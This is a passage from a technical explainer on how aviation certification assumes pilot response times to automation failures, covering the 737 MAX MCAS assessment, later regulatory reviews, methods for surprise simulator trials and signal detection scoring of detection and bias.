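The fixed delay reduces the effect of the test pilot's foreknowledge, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised, because the delay is meant to stop an alert pilot from correcting the failure at once. The 1968 circular also forbids telling the pilot when an approach failure will occur. Foreknowledge can still shorten the recognition time if the testers rely on the pilot to signal recognition, because a pilot who expects a malfunction will be looking for one.

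The larger problem arises when someone uses the prescribed delay to predict how pilots will respond. The test does not show that pilots will recognise the failure or choose the right action. The test pilot has already learned how to recover, so has no decision to make.

The original justification has also weakened. Sherry and Bashatah argue that as autopilots become more reliable and alerts improve, pilots may watch the automation less closely than the FAA assumed in 1968. Better equipment could make failures rarer but also make the prescribed delay less realistic. The effect on safety depends on which change is larger.

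Some emergencies call for a much longer response delay. In 2009, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport, lost almost all thrust and ditched in the Hudson River. The NTSB later had pilots try to return to an airport in a simulator. Some reached a runway by turning back immediately, but that left no time to understand the emergency or choose where to land. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back and failed to reach the runway.

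The 35 seconds was also an assumption, and a single run is little evidence of the range of times crews might need. But investigators chose the figure to suit the decision the crew faced. A four-second delay would have made turning back look far more promising than it was.

### How the 737 MAX assessment relied on a quick response

The 737 MAX had a new software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Before both accidents, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly.

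In its safety assessment, Boeing graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Boeing based that grade on the assumption that pilots would counter the movement by pulling back on the control column and using the trim switches, and would cut off power to the stabiliser motor if necessary.

Boeing tested this response in a simulator. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the assumptions behind the assessment, the engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the stall warning shaking the control column, and without the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same fault would trigger. The crews on the accident flights had to deal with all of these together.

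At least one test result should have raised doubts about assuming that pilots would respond quickly. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds, over twice the usual four-second assumption, to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. One slow run can't establish how often airline pilots would be that slow, but the severity grade did change with the response time.

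A fixed-delay test has one failure, one wait and one recovery, but MCAS could start again after the pilot had corrected it, so even a prompt, correct first response did not end the failure. The Lion Air crew countered it many times without cutting off the motor.

### What the reviews found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the problem to a change in how manufacturers used the FAA's guidance. According to GAMA's summary of the review, the FAA had written its timings for test pilots, but manufacturers seemed to design on the assumption that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. Manufacturers did not have to justify a recognition time of one second or more, so they could adopt an optimistic figure without evidence.

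The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's recognition and reaction times, but it did find evidence against them. In several FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Those pilots may differ from airline crews in training and equipment, but the panel also cited accident analyses and NASA's experiment with airline pilots as evidence against the FAA's times.

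The panel concluded that response times depend on the malfunction, the circumstances, the action required and the individual pilot, so this evidence does not provide a better single delay for all failures. The panel recommended that the FAA base its times on scientific studies that account for the operating environment and the effect of surprise. Raising the standard delay from four seconds to ten would make the test more demanding, but ten seconds could be just as unrealistic for a confusing failure.

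The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider the 737 MAX assessments that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, taking account of every alert and indication the crew might face. It asked for the same review of other airliners. In Recommendation A-19-13, it called for robust methods of validating assumptions about pilot recognition and response, and in another it asked the FAA to add those methods to its regulations and guidance. The rest dealt with informing foreign regulators and with displays that help crews diagnose failures.

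A special committee reviewing the FAA's certification process gave similar advice. According to the FAA (2022), the committee recommended testing several kinds of failure against the skills expected of crews and using the results in the safety assessment. It also wanted manufacturers to share their assumptions with airlines, whose experience could confirm or contradict them. The FAA replied that it would evaluate existing regulations, policy and industry standards, but it did not commit to changing them.

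Prompting a pilot can easily shorten a measured response time, though not a prescribed three-second wait. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the 737 MAX was being recertified. Measured times are better evidence than fixed delays only if people with a stake in the result do not prepare the participants.

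### What US authorities now require

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The Act requires assumed response times to have test data or other technical support and to reflect the scientific consensus among human factors experts. This requirement applies to new and amended types of airliner with 30 or more passenger seats, and to their cargo versions.

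Another provision covers changes to existing designs. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as such a change. The Act requires the FAA to write regulations under which a manufacturer must assess how every significant change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must update the assessment when the design changes again, and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. This provision addresses the risk that a manufacturer makes a function more powerful after assessing it. A further provision covers the choice of pilots for operational evaluations.

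The Act also required an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots. The reviewers had to consider differences in pilot training around the world and failures that trigger several alerts, which may conflict. The FAA then has to issue whatever regulations it considers necessary to carry out the recommendations.

This arrangement weakens the requirement for realistic response times, because the requirement takes effect only once those regulations exist. Congress set no date for them in the text GAMA reproduces, and it let the FAA decide which ones are needed. A manufacturer could therefore face no new obligation for years, even if the reviewers found serious faults in the old assumptions.

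The expert review has not led the FAA to withdraw section 25.255 or the autopilot circular. In June 2026, section 25.255 still had its 1978 wording, and the FAA lists the circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), as active. Fixed delays remain an accepted way to test an autopilot failure. In August 2024, the FAA published new guidance on system safety assessment, AC 25.1309-1B, which it drafted to bring US and European practice closer together.

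Section 25.1302, which predates the 737 MAX accidents, covers the cockpit more broadly. Manufacturers must show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the installed equipment, using each item alone and all of it together. The equipment must also help crews manage errors that can reasonably be expected. The rule gives no response time, but it provides a basis for asking what happens when one fault sets off several systems. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not cover that situation.

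Under the guidance on 25.1302, manufacturers should match their validation effort to the risk, doing more when the crew's task is critical, when they are less confident in the assumed response, or when the design is new, complex or highly integrated. This leaves room for judgement, so a manufacturer that is confident in a mistaken assumption may test it too little.

### What European authorities require

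The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own version of 25.1302 and proposed an update to it in November 2022. That year it also published CM-SA-002, a certification memo on human factors in functional hazard assessments, which includes a point on the crew's response. The 737 MAX assumptions entered the safety case at this assessment stage, well before any test flight. EASA's certification memos explain its position but do not bind manufacturers.

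It did not settle how to check those assumptions. In 2023, GAMA still found no guidance on a structured method for validating the crew responses assumed in a hazard assessment. It proposed that industry write this guidance and cover workload, procedures and errors as well as response time. GAMA's members would have to do the work, which makes its view that current guidance is insufficient somewhat more credible.

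EASA is preparing separate requirements for artificial intelligence. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning classifies systems by how they divide authority between the person and the machine, from those that help a person decide to those that act without supervision. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The proposal does not bind manufacturers, but it shows them early what evidence EASA may expect.

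Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies and override their output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

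Article 14 applies only indirectly to aircraft that EASA certifies. The European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. For most other high-risk systems, the Act originally set a compliance date of August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The article doesn't specify a response time or a test. A provider can satisfy the wording about a stop button and still leave the overseer too little time to press it. To avoid this, the provider must also work out how quickly the overseer has to act and check that people can act in that time.

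## Running simulator trials with unexpected failures

In a simulator trial, testers insert a failure that the operator does not expect, then measure how soon the operator notices it and what they do about it. Fixed-delay flight tests provide neither result. A trial has six steps:

1. Choose operators who resemble the people who will use the system.
2. Give them the training that those people will get.
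3. Build an ordinary flight with ordinary duties.
4. Insert the failure without warning.
5. Record when the failure began and when the operator noticed it and acted.
6. Debrief the operator.

The wrong descent on approach, which sets off no alert and leaves the pilot 14 seconds to act, is a convenient example.

### Choosing the operators

Test pilots are the easiest participants to find, because manufacturers already employ them, but they can be much faster than the pilots who will fly the aircraft in service. In *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) put eight test pilots and eight airline pilots through three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator. In two of them an alert identified the problem, and the groups responded about equally fast. After a wind shear warning, the test pilots took 3.96 seconds on average to set full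 thrust and the airline pilots took 4.05 seconds. When the adjustable tail surface jammed, the test pilots tried the manual trim after 5.54 seconds and the airline pilots after 4.86. In the third emergency, the pilots had to work out for themselves that blocked tubes had made the airspeed reading wrong. The test pilots had the aircraft level after 23.38 seconds and the airline pilots after 42.63.

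A manufacturer that tried only the two alerted emergencies would have concluded that test pilots make good stand-ins. The 19-second gap in the third emergency probably has several causes. The test pilots averaged about 3,400 more flight hours. The measured time also included leveling the aircraft, so some of the gap may come from how well they flew rather than how soon they noticed.

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) say in their literature review for the FAA, *Human Factors Information and Processes*, that experts in any field diagnose problems with different strategies from novices, so professional test pilots are a poor guide to what ordinary pilots will do.

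GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) ranks pilots as candidates for certification tests, putting those who work for airlines and other operators first and development test pilots last. GAMA would exclude any test pilot who helped develop the design or write the scenario. It recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000 hours. Both members of a crew should come from the same operator, so they are used to the same procedures.

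Including foreign pilots is more contentious. The 2020 Act requires the FAA's operational evaluations to include airline pilots with varying experience and pilots from foreign airlines. FAA staff interviewed by Cardosi and colleagues welcomed the airline pilots but thought foreign pilots would make the results harder to interpret, since the FAA has no control over their training. The review also cites a finding that crews whose first language was not English took longer to respond to malfunctions because they had trouble with the technical wording.

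That finding is a reason to include such crews if the manufacturer will sell the aircraft abroad. Both 737 MAX accidents involved airlines outside the United States. A trial that leaves out people who find a checklist hard to read will make the checklist look better than it is.

GAMA suggests three to five crews, including any from the certification authority. With so few, testers can find a problem that affects most crews but will probably miss one that affects one crew in twenty. If only one pilot's response matters, GAMA accepts a "confederate" as the other pilot, who knows the script and flies with three to five different participants. The tester has more control because the confederate can keep the participant busy at the right moment. But a confederate who stays silent withholds help that a real colleague might give, and one who glances at the wrong instrument could give the failure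 away. If the safety assessment relies on the crew as a whole, the testers should use real crews.

### Training the operators

GAMA recommends enough training before the trial to rule out lack of training as the cause of a mistake. This is sensible for finding faults in the design, but less suitable for predicting what happens in service, where some pilots will have trained long ago. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) reports two trials run for the FAA with pilots of light aircraft. Pilots in the second trial had received their last autopilot training a median of three years earlier, and 64% had not flown with an autopilot in more than six months.

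Recent practice can determine whether crews pass. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports that Mike Gillen, an airline captain, tested 40 two-pilot crews from a major US airline. About half first had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a routine for sudden emergencies. These crews learned to set the nose on the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings and only then work out what was wrong.

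Each crew then flew one of two scenarios. In the first, ice blocked the airspeed sensors at high altitude and the automatic flight system dropped out. In the second, the crew ran into a landing gear warning on approach, after a delay that had used up much of their fuel. Evaluators scored each crew from 1 to 5, with 3 as the FAA standard for an airline pilot certificate:

| Scenario | Crews without the practice | Crews with the practice |
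|---|---|---|
| High altitude | 2.67 | 3.72 |
| Low altitude | 2.60 | 3.70 |

An hour of practice therefore moved the average crew from below the standard to above it, so the training Gillen was testing worked in the short term. But a tester who gave every participant that hour would overestimate how well crews in service would perform, unless airlines gave the same practice and repeated it often enough for the effect to last.

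The surprise stall trial described earlier probably has the same bias. Landman and colleagues had their pilots practise eight recoveries beforehand, four of them from stalls, and repeat the last one until they succeeded. Most pilots still began the surprise recovery incorrectly. Pilots who had not practised a stall for months might have done worse.

Training can also reveal the failure in advance. GAMA warns that if the instructor dwells on one alert, crews may expect to see it in the test. For the wrong-descent trial, the training should cover the whole autopilot, including how to disconnect it, without spending extra time on unwanted descents.

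### Building a routine flight

Pilots tend to expect trouble in a simulator because they do much of their emergency training there, so testers need to give them another reason for the visit. Beringer and Harris told participants that the study was about routine use of autopilots and which features pilots found useful. Landman and colleagues supported their cover story about sensory illusions by adding questions about disorientation to the questionnaire that pilots filled in beforehand. Zheng and colleagues instead told their pilots to deal with unexpected events by using the alarms, displays and manual, so even the 42.63 seconds may be shorter than airline pilots would take on an ordinary flight.

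The flight also needs to keep the pilot busy. Beringer and Harris had their pilots talk to air traffic control, follow headings, track radio beacons, fly an instrument approach and look out for other aircraft. They staged two encounters with another airplane so that the pilots had traffic to spot. In the wrong-descent trial, the pilot could be running the landing checklist, answering a radio call and looking for the runway.

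Some testers prefer an artificial task, such as the sickness rating in the stall experiment, because it lets them control where the pilot is looking when the failure begins. To separate the effect of that distraction from that of surprise, they would need another group of pilots who do the same task but know the failure is coming.

Longer uneventful flights are more realistic because attention drifts when nothing happens, but they are expensive because an hour of simulator time may produce only one response. Beringer and Harris's flights averaged 1.2 hours, close to the one hour their pilots gave as typical for a real flight with the autopilot. In the stall experiment, pilots flew level for only about three minutes between the briefing and the stall.

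How often pilots miss unexpected events also varies with the phase of flight. *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010) pooled the results of 26 simulator studies for NASA. Pilots missed 47% of unexpected events in cruise, 39% on arrival and approach, and 20% while taxiing. Pilots may watch more closely near the ground, or the difference may come from where the events appeared, since those in cruise tended to appear on the instruments and those on approach outside the window. Beringer and Harris gave some pilots a trim failure on approach and others the same failure in a climb, and found no significant difference in response times, which gives little support to the FAA's assumption that pilots react sooner on approach.

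Even in a convincing simulator flight, participants can perform worse than they would in a real aircraft. Gore and colleagues suspect that participants go along with odd instructions in a simulator that they would question in a real aircraft, which would make the miss rate too high. Similarly, a pilot might see the autopilot descend too fast and assume it is a quirk of the simulator. Cardosi and colleagues advise treating simulator performance as the best case, but that advice does not hold if participants stop believing what they see.

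### One surprise or several failures

After the first failure, the pilot knows that the trial includes failures. In the studies that Gore and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 94 of 195 first events (48%) and 181 of 625 later events (29%). In three studies that also recorded times, pilots took an average of 2.62 seconds to notice the first event and 1.50 seconds to notice later ones, though with so few studies the difference was not statistically significant.

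Repeated failures can distort a result. If a tester gives each pilot five failures and pilots miss them at these rates, the overall miss rate will be (48 + 4 × 29) ÷ 5, or about 33%. The tester would report that pilots miss a third of failures, even though they missed nearly half of the first failures, which were the only real surprises.

The effect may depend on where the pilot has to look. For events outside the window, the miss rate fell from 50% on the first event to 23% on later ones. For events inside the cockpit, it was 41% for both first and later events. Gore and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect trouble on the instruments. If so, repetition might do less harm in the wrong-descent trial, at least in cloud, where the instruments give the only cue. But the cockpit figure for first events comes from only 34 cases, too few to rely on.

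In the same report, Gore and colleagues use a model of attention that helps explain why expectation matters. In this model, a pilot is more likely to look at a display if a change on it stands out, if it changes often and if it matters to the task, and less likely if looking there takes effort. A pilot whose autopilot has held the glide path on every approach for years has little reason to keep checking it until it fails once in the simulator.

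Psychologists call this decline in checking complacency, and Gore and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as good documentation of it. Their own evidence is thin. In two studies, pilots whose detection aid failed to report an event took 7.65 seconds on average to notice it, compared with 5.05 seconds for pilots with no aid, but the difference was far from significant. The direction of the difference is still a warning for testers, because very reliable automation will fail much more often in a trial than in service. Beringer and Harris, for example, inserted four failures in little more than an hour.

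The researchers gave each pilot several failures because pilots differ so much in response time that it helps to compare each pilot with themselves. They left 13 to 15 minutes between failures to keep one from interfering with the next. That gives the pilot time to settle down, but the pilot still remembers the earlier failure.

Giving each person one surprise avoids the problem, but testers then need a new participant for every response. Gillen tested 40 crews but got only 20 results for each scenario, nine or ten of them from crews without the special training. Participants may also tell their colleagues what to expect, so testers should ask them to keep the failure secret until the trial is over.

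A good cover story can make a second failure surprising again. Some of Landman and colleagues' pilots flew an announced stall before the surprise one, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the pilots who flew the surprise stall first. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Beringer and Harris reused some participants after nine months and found that they performed no differently from newcomers. This is only limited reassurance, because all of the pilots met four failures in the session, and the newcomers also knew about them after the first.

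For most purposes, the best compromise is to begin with a single surprise failure, use the rest of the session for other failures, and analyse the first response separately. The later responses still show whether pilots choose the right action and can carry it out, but they are weak evidence of whether pilots would have noticed a failure they weren't expecting.

### Inserting the failure without warning

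A tester has to decide whether the failure should cause surprise or startle. Landman and colleagues describe surprise as a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. A surprised pilot has to make sense of the situation before acting. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and the acute stress that comes with it can disturb both thinking and control of the aircraft. The wrong descent would cause surprise but little startle, so adding a bang for drama would change what the trial measures.

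According to research Gillen cited, a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, twice the time available in the wrong descent. But impaired pilots can still act, and all of Gillen's crews eventually recovered.

A silent failure tests whether the pilot monitors the automation, while an alerted one tests whether the alert works. The trial should use whichever form the real failure would take and include all its alerts and side effects, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out. Testers should not assume that an alert makes a failure easy to handle. In their second trial, Beringer and Harris gave half of the pilots a warning tone when the trim ran away nose-down. Thirteen of the 24 flights ended with the aircraft going too fast or descending rapidly close to the ground, seven with the tone and six without. In the first trial, two pilots never heard the tone, possibly because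 of high-frequency hearing loss.

The simulated failure can also be a textbook case or an atypical one. Cardosi and colleagues report Clewley and Nixon's finding that atypical events led to more errors and longer response times in simulated flight than a random selection of safety events did. According to Zheng and colleagues, responses to the familiar emergencies varied little between pilots in the Boeing 747 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* reports Geven's explanation that pilots have trouble with unfamiliar versions because they must learn to recognize an emergency in its many forms, which routine drills don't teach.

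Testers should therefore include versions of a failure that differ from the textbook case. In the wrong-descent trial, some pilots could get a plain descent in smooth air. For others, the descent could begin just as the aircraft meets a gust, so that they could blame the gust for the first few seconds.

Finally, the simulator must not reveal the failure in advance. The stall experiment's designers set the trim to move without any noise from the trim wheels, and all 20 pilots later reported that they had not noticed it. The stall also began about five seconds before the aircraft reached the landmark, before the pilots had any reason to expect a problem. Some flights should have no failure, which also lets testers count needless interventions.

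### Marking onset, recognition and first action

Testers should write down how they will identify each moment before they run the trial. Otherwise they may choose a definition that suits the data. For the wrong descent, the definitions could be:

| Moment | How the tester identifies it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Failure onset | The simulator logs the command that starts the descent | The instruments may show nothing unusual for another second or two |
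| Recognition | The pilot remarks on the descent, reaches for the disconnect button or keeps looking at the vertical speed | Pilots can look without noticing, or notice without any outward sign |
| First corrective action | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the control column back past a set threshold | Pilots also move the controls for other reasons |
| Return to safety | The aircraft stops descending | The time depends on the aircraft as well as the pilot |

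The onset of the failure is the easiest time to record because the testers cause the failure. If they start timing at an alert, they leave out any time the alerting system took to detect the problem. Zheng and colleagues timed responses to wind shear from the alert and responses to unreliable airspeed from the blockage, so the two times cover different intervals.

Recognition is the hardest to measure. An eye tracker can record when the pilot first looked at the vertical speed indicator, but the pilot may not have noticed the change, since people often miss unexpected changes, even conspicuous ones. A look is better evidence when something else follows it, such as a second look at the altimeter or a hand moving towards the controls. Speech is clearer evidence, especially in a two-pilot crew, where pilots normally tell each other about problems. Asking a lone pilot to call out anything unusual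 would produce more speech, but it would also prompt the pilot to watch for it.

Testers also have to distinguish noticing that something is wrong from knowing what it is. In Beringer and Harris's trial, the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, drifted slowly to one side, and the autopilot followed it and banked the aircraft. On average, the pilots had the wings level again after 22 seconds but needed 49 seconds to diagnose the general problem and 59 to identify the failed instrument. If the testers had counted diagnosis as recognition, they would have recorded the average pilot as recognising the failure long after correcting its effect.

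If the evidence of when the operator recognized the failure is poor, it is better to report only the response time, since the deadline applies to the action. Separating recognition time from reaction time is mainly useful for deciding what to fix, since slow recognition suggests a problem with the cue and a slow reaction suggests a problem with the procedure or the controls.

A control input needs a threshold to serve as an objective marker of the pilot's response. One of Beringer and Harris's pilots made an input 0.33 seconds after the nose began to drift at 0.2 degrees per second. The nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree by then, so the input was almost certainly a coincidence. To guard against this, Landman and colleagues recorded two minutes of normal flight for each pilot. They then added up the pilot's pitch inputs after the disturbance began and looked for the first moment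 when the running total moved more than five standard deviations from its average in normal flight. They also checked each result by eye, and corrected one for a pilot who had made a small push lasting about a second before starting the real recovery.

Which action the tester times matters as much as the threshold. When a fault rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second, all of Beringer and Harris's pilots responded in some way within five seconds, with a mean of 3.17 seconds. The mean time to disconnect the autopilot was 7.29 seconds, because a few pilots struggled with the controls first, one for more than 40 seconds. The median was 3.11 seconds for both measures, so a tester who reported only the mean time to disconnect would make the typical pilot look more than twice as slow.

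A quick first response can also be the wrong one. When the trim ran away nose-down, half of the pilots had responded within about six seconds. Most pressed the disconnect button on the control wheel, but that stopped the trim only while they held it down. To end the failure, they had to pull a circuit breaker, which took them 36 seconds on average. This failure ended 13 of the 24 flights, even though most first responses were fairly prompt.

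### Operators who never respond

Simulator trials raise the same problem as the road accidents described earlier, where the average left out drivers who never acted. In their first trial, Beringer and Harris inserted a slow pitch drift. Three of the 29 pilots never diagnosed it and flew by hand against the still-engaged autopilot. The researchers excluded those three pilots from the average, along with one extreme time.

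Leaving out slow or unusual responders can change the conclusion. When the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees per second, 18 of the 29 pilots disconnected it as their first significant action. Beringer and Harris concluded that nine seconds would be enough for 90% of the sample, but that figure describes those 18. Only about 60% of all the pilots had disconnected by then. Most of the others were overpowering the autopilot or steering it with a button on the control wheel, so many had probably noticed the fault in time, but they had not removed it. A designer who assumes pilots will disconnect within nine seconds needs to know about these pilots.

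In the wrong descent trial, the average response time can be misleading. Suppose 20 pilots fly it. Fifteen act before the deadline, after nine seconds on average, two act at 16 seconds, and three do nothing. The mean for the pilots who acted is 9.8 seconds, more than four seconds before the deadline, even though five of the 20 pilots missed it.

Testers should therefore report the misses alongside the times, and decide in advance when a run ends. Beringer and Harris froze the simulator if the aircraft flew too fast, or if it was still descending rapidly within 100 ft of the ground. If a pilot has not acted when the run stops, the tester knows only that the response time is longer than the run. The median is still usable if more than half of the pilots respond, because it doesn't depend on exactly how slow the slowest ones are.

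Cardosi and colleagues describe an experiment by Dehais and colleagues in which air traffic control told 16 pilots at a French aerospace school to speed up and descend. The automation levelled the aircraft off to keep it from going too fast, which surprised nine of the pilots. Only seven pilots understood what was happening and reduced speed, after a mean of 18 seconds. That mean leaves out the other nine, who never solved the problem. When the researchers added cues that pointed out the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation, all of the pilots responded appropriately.

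Removing outliers is equally risky. Cardosi and colleagues found that the FAA's evaluation boards used to rely on expert judgement to decide when to discount a pilot's performance, and did not document the decision. Some exclusions are legitimate, for example if the simulator malfunctions. But the slowest few results are the first to be removed as outliers, and a designer needs them to estimate the time that only one crew in 20 exceeds.

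### Debriefing

The first purpose of the debriefing is to check that the failure surprised the pilots. Landman and colleagues asked their pilots whether they had expected an upset, and had them rate their surprise, startle and confusion from 0 to 10. They also took physiological measurements. They note that Casner and colleagues reported no such check in the 747 experiment, which makes it harder to know how much of the pilots' difficulty came from surprise. Testers should ask about surprise before they explain the trial's real purpose, since pilots who have just heard it may feel that they suspected it all along.

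Interviews can also show why a pilot was slow. Of the pilots in Beringer and Harris's first trial who described their strategy, 11 favoured disconnecting a faulty autopilot at once or something close to it. Five preferred to keep flying while they diagnosed the problem, and seven said it depended on the failure. Some owners of light aircraft have a reason to wait, because describing the fault helps the technician and lowers the repair bill. A louder alert would not make such a pilot disconnect sooner, because the delay is deliberate.

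Testers should also explain the trial to participants before they leave. GAMA warns that repeated demanding failures can tire pilots and reduce their confidence. Pilots may also repeat a response from the trial in another aircraft where it is wrong, so testers should tell them which aircraft each procedure, such as pulling circuit breakers, applies to.

### How long pilots take

Published response times range from about a second to several minutes:

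| Event | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance command, early trial | Command | Control input | 1 to 7 s |
| Collision-avoidance command after a 40-second traffic alert | Command | Control input | Under 2 s |
| Alert that requires immediate action | Alert | Start of response | 8 to 11 s |
| Roll at 12 to 15 degrees per second | Failure | Autopilot disconnected | Median 3.1 s, slowest 43 s |
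| Roll at 6 degrees per second | Failure | Autopilot disconnected | Median 8.5 s, slowest 107 s |
| Slow nose-down drift | Failure | First response | Median 12.5 s, slowest 74 s |
| Failed attitude indicator | Failure | First diagnosis | Median 35 s, slowest 263 s |

The first three rows come from Cardosi and colleagues' review and the rest from Beringer and Harris.

The figure of 8 to 11 seconds for urgent alerts comes from simulator studies that Boucek and colleagues ran on one aircraft in the early 1980s. Pilots took two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it. The decision took more than half the time, which may explain why pilots respond faster to a collision-avoidance system that tells them to climb or descend and leaves them little to decide. They took longer when the system reversed a command, for example from descend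 to climb. Under the FAA's manual for the system, pilots are expected to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but some in the early trial took up to seven. Pilots in the later trial had a traffic alert 40 seconds ahead and received several commands in one session, so the times of under two seconds partly reflect practice and expectation.

Among silent failures, pilots respond sooner to those that move the aircraft faster, and slower failures can be more dangerous. The runaway roll led to an average maximum bank of 38 degrees, while the failed attitude indicator, which rolled the aircraft more slowly, led to 48 degrees. A manufacturer that tested only the most violent failure would have missed the larger deviation.

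None of these times can replace a trial of the wrong descent. If the designer added an alert that sounded as soon as the descent began, the pilot would have three to six seconds to spare, based on Boucek's figures. Without an alert, the closest match is the slow nose-down drift. Half of the pilots responded to it within 12.5 seconds, which meets the deadline, but the slowest took more than a minute. They were flying a light aircraft alone, and an airline crew has a second pilot who might notice sooner. But the drift was one of four failures in the session, so some of those pilots were already expecting trouble.

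## Scoring detection and correct action as well as speed

A response time shows when a pilot acted, but not whether the pilot had noticed anything. Suppose a pilot took over from the autopilot at random, once every ten seconds on average, without looking at the instruments. In a trial of the wrong descent, this pilot would meet the 14-second deadline about three times in four. Pilots don't fly this way, but a nervous pilot who takes over at every small needle movement gains the same kind of advantage.

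Average response time leaves out pilots who never respond, and it treats a pilot who correctly pulls up the same as one who presses the wrong button. Testers therefore also have to score misses, needless interventions, whether the pilot took the right action, and how the event ended.

### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a person can tell two situations apart from how readily the person reports that something is there. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of a memory test. Someone who says "yes" to all 25 faces from an earlier list may have an excellent memory, or may say "yes" to any face. The examiner can tell which only by also showing faces that were not on the list.

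In a failure trial, normal approaches serve the same purpose as the new faces. Forty pilots could each fly five normal approaches and then a sixth on which the wrong descent begins at 600 ft. On every approach, the testers score the 14 seconds after the aircraft passes 600 ft. This gives 200 normal segments and 40 with a failure, and each pilot still meets only one surprise. Suppose the pilots catch 34 of the 40 failures before the deadline and intervene needlessly in 10 of the 200 normal segments.

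According to the theory, each segment gives the pilot some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Failures usually give more of it than normal flight does, but a gust can make a normal approach look suspicious. The pilot intervenes when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence in failures and in normal flight, measured in standard deviations. *Bias*, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

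d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

H is the share of failures the operator catches, and F is the share of normal segments in which the operator intervenes needlessly. z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In the example, H is 0.85 and F is 0.05, so z(H) is 1.04 and z(F) is −1.64. Sensitivity is 1.04 + 1.64 = 2.68, and bias is −(1.04 − 1.64) ÷ 2 = 0.30.

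A sensitivity of zero means that the pilots could not tell failures from normal flight. A positive bias means that they were reluctant to intervene, and a negative bias means that they intervened readily. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses these meanings, so bias values from two reports can be compared directly only if both use the same sign convention.

Two more groups of 40 pilots show why both numbers matter:

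| Group | Failures caught | Needless interventions | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 of 40 | 10 of 200 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Second | 38 of 40 | 30 of 200 | 2.68 | −0.30 |
| Third | 38 of 40 | 80 of 200 | 1.90 | −0.70 |

The first two groups are equally good at recognising the failure, but the second is more willing to suspect one. The third is worse at recognising it and makes up for that by intervening in 40% of normal segments. A tester who looked only at the failures would miss these differences and rank the second and third groups equal, ahead of the first. Better displays might help the third group, while the second may only need different instructions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns of the same confusion when language models check another system's recommendations, since a checker's accuracy can change because it distinguishes errors better or because it has become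 more likely to flag any recommendation as wrong.

The figures also depend on how the testers divide normal flight. If they split each normal segment into two seven-second segments, the same ten needless interventions would be spread over 400 segments, and sensitivity would rise to 3.00 although the pilots had performed no differently. Normal segments should therefore be as long as the time the pilots have to catch a failure.

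Because each pilot gets only one surprise, testers have to pool results across pilots. Stanislaw and Todorov would pool only people with comparable sensitivity and bias. Pooling the first two groups in the table, for example, gives a sensitivity of 2.56, slightly below that of either group. The formula also gives an infinite result if pilots catch every failure. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of failures caught and to the number of needless interventions, and 1 to the number of segments of each kind. With this correction, z(H) is 2.25 for pilots who catch 40 of 40 failures but 1.69 for those who catch 10 of 10, so the size of the trial affects the result.

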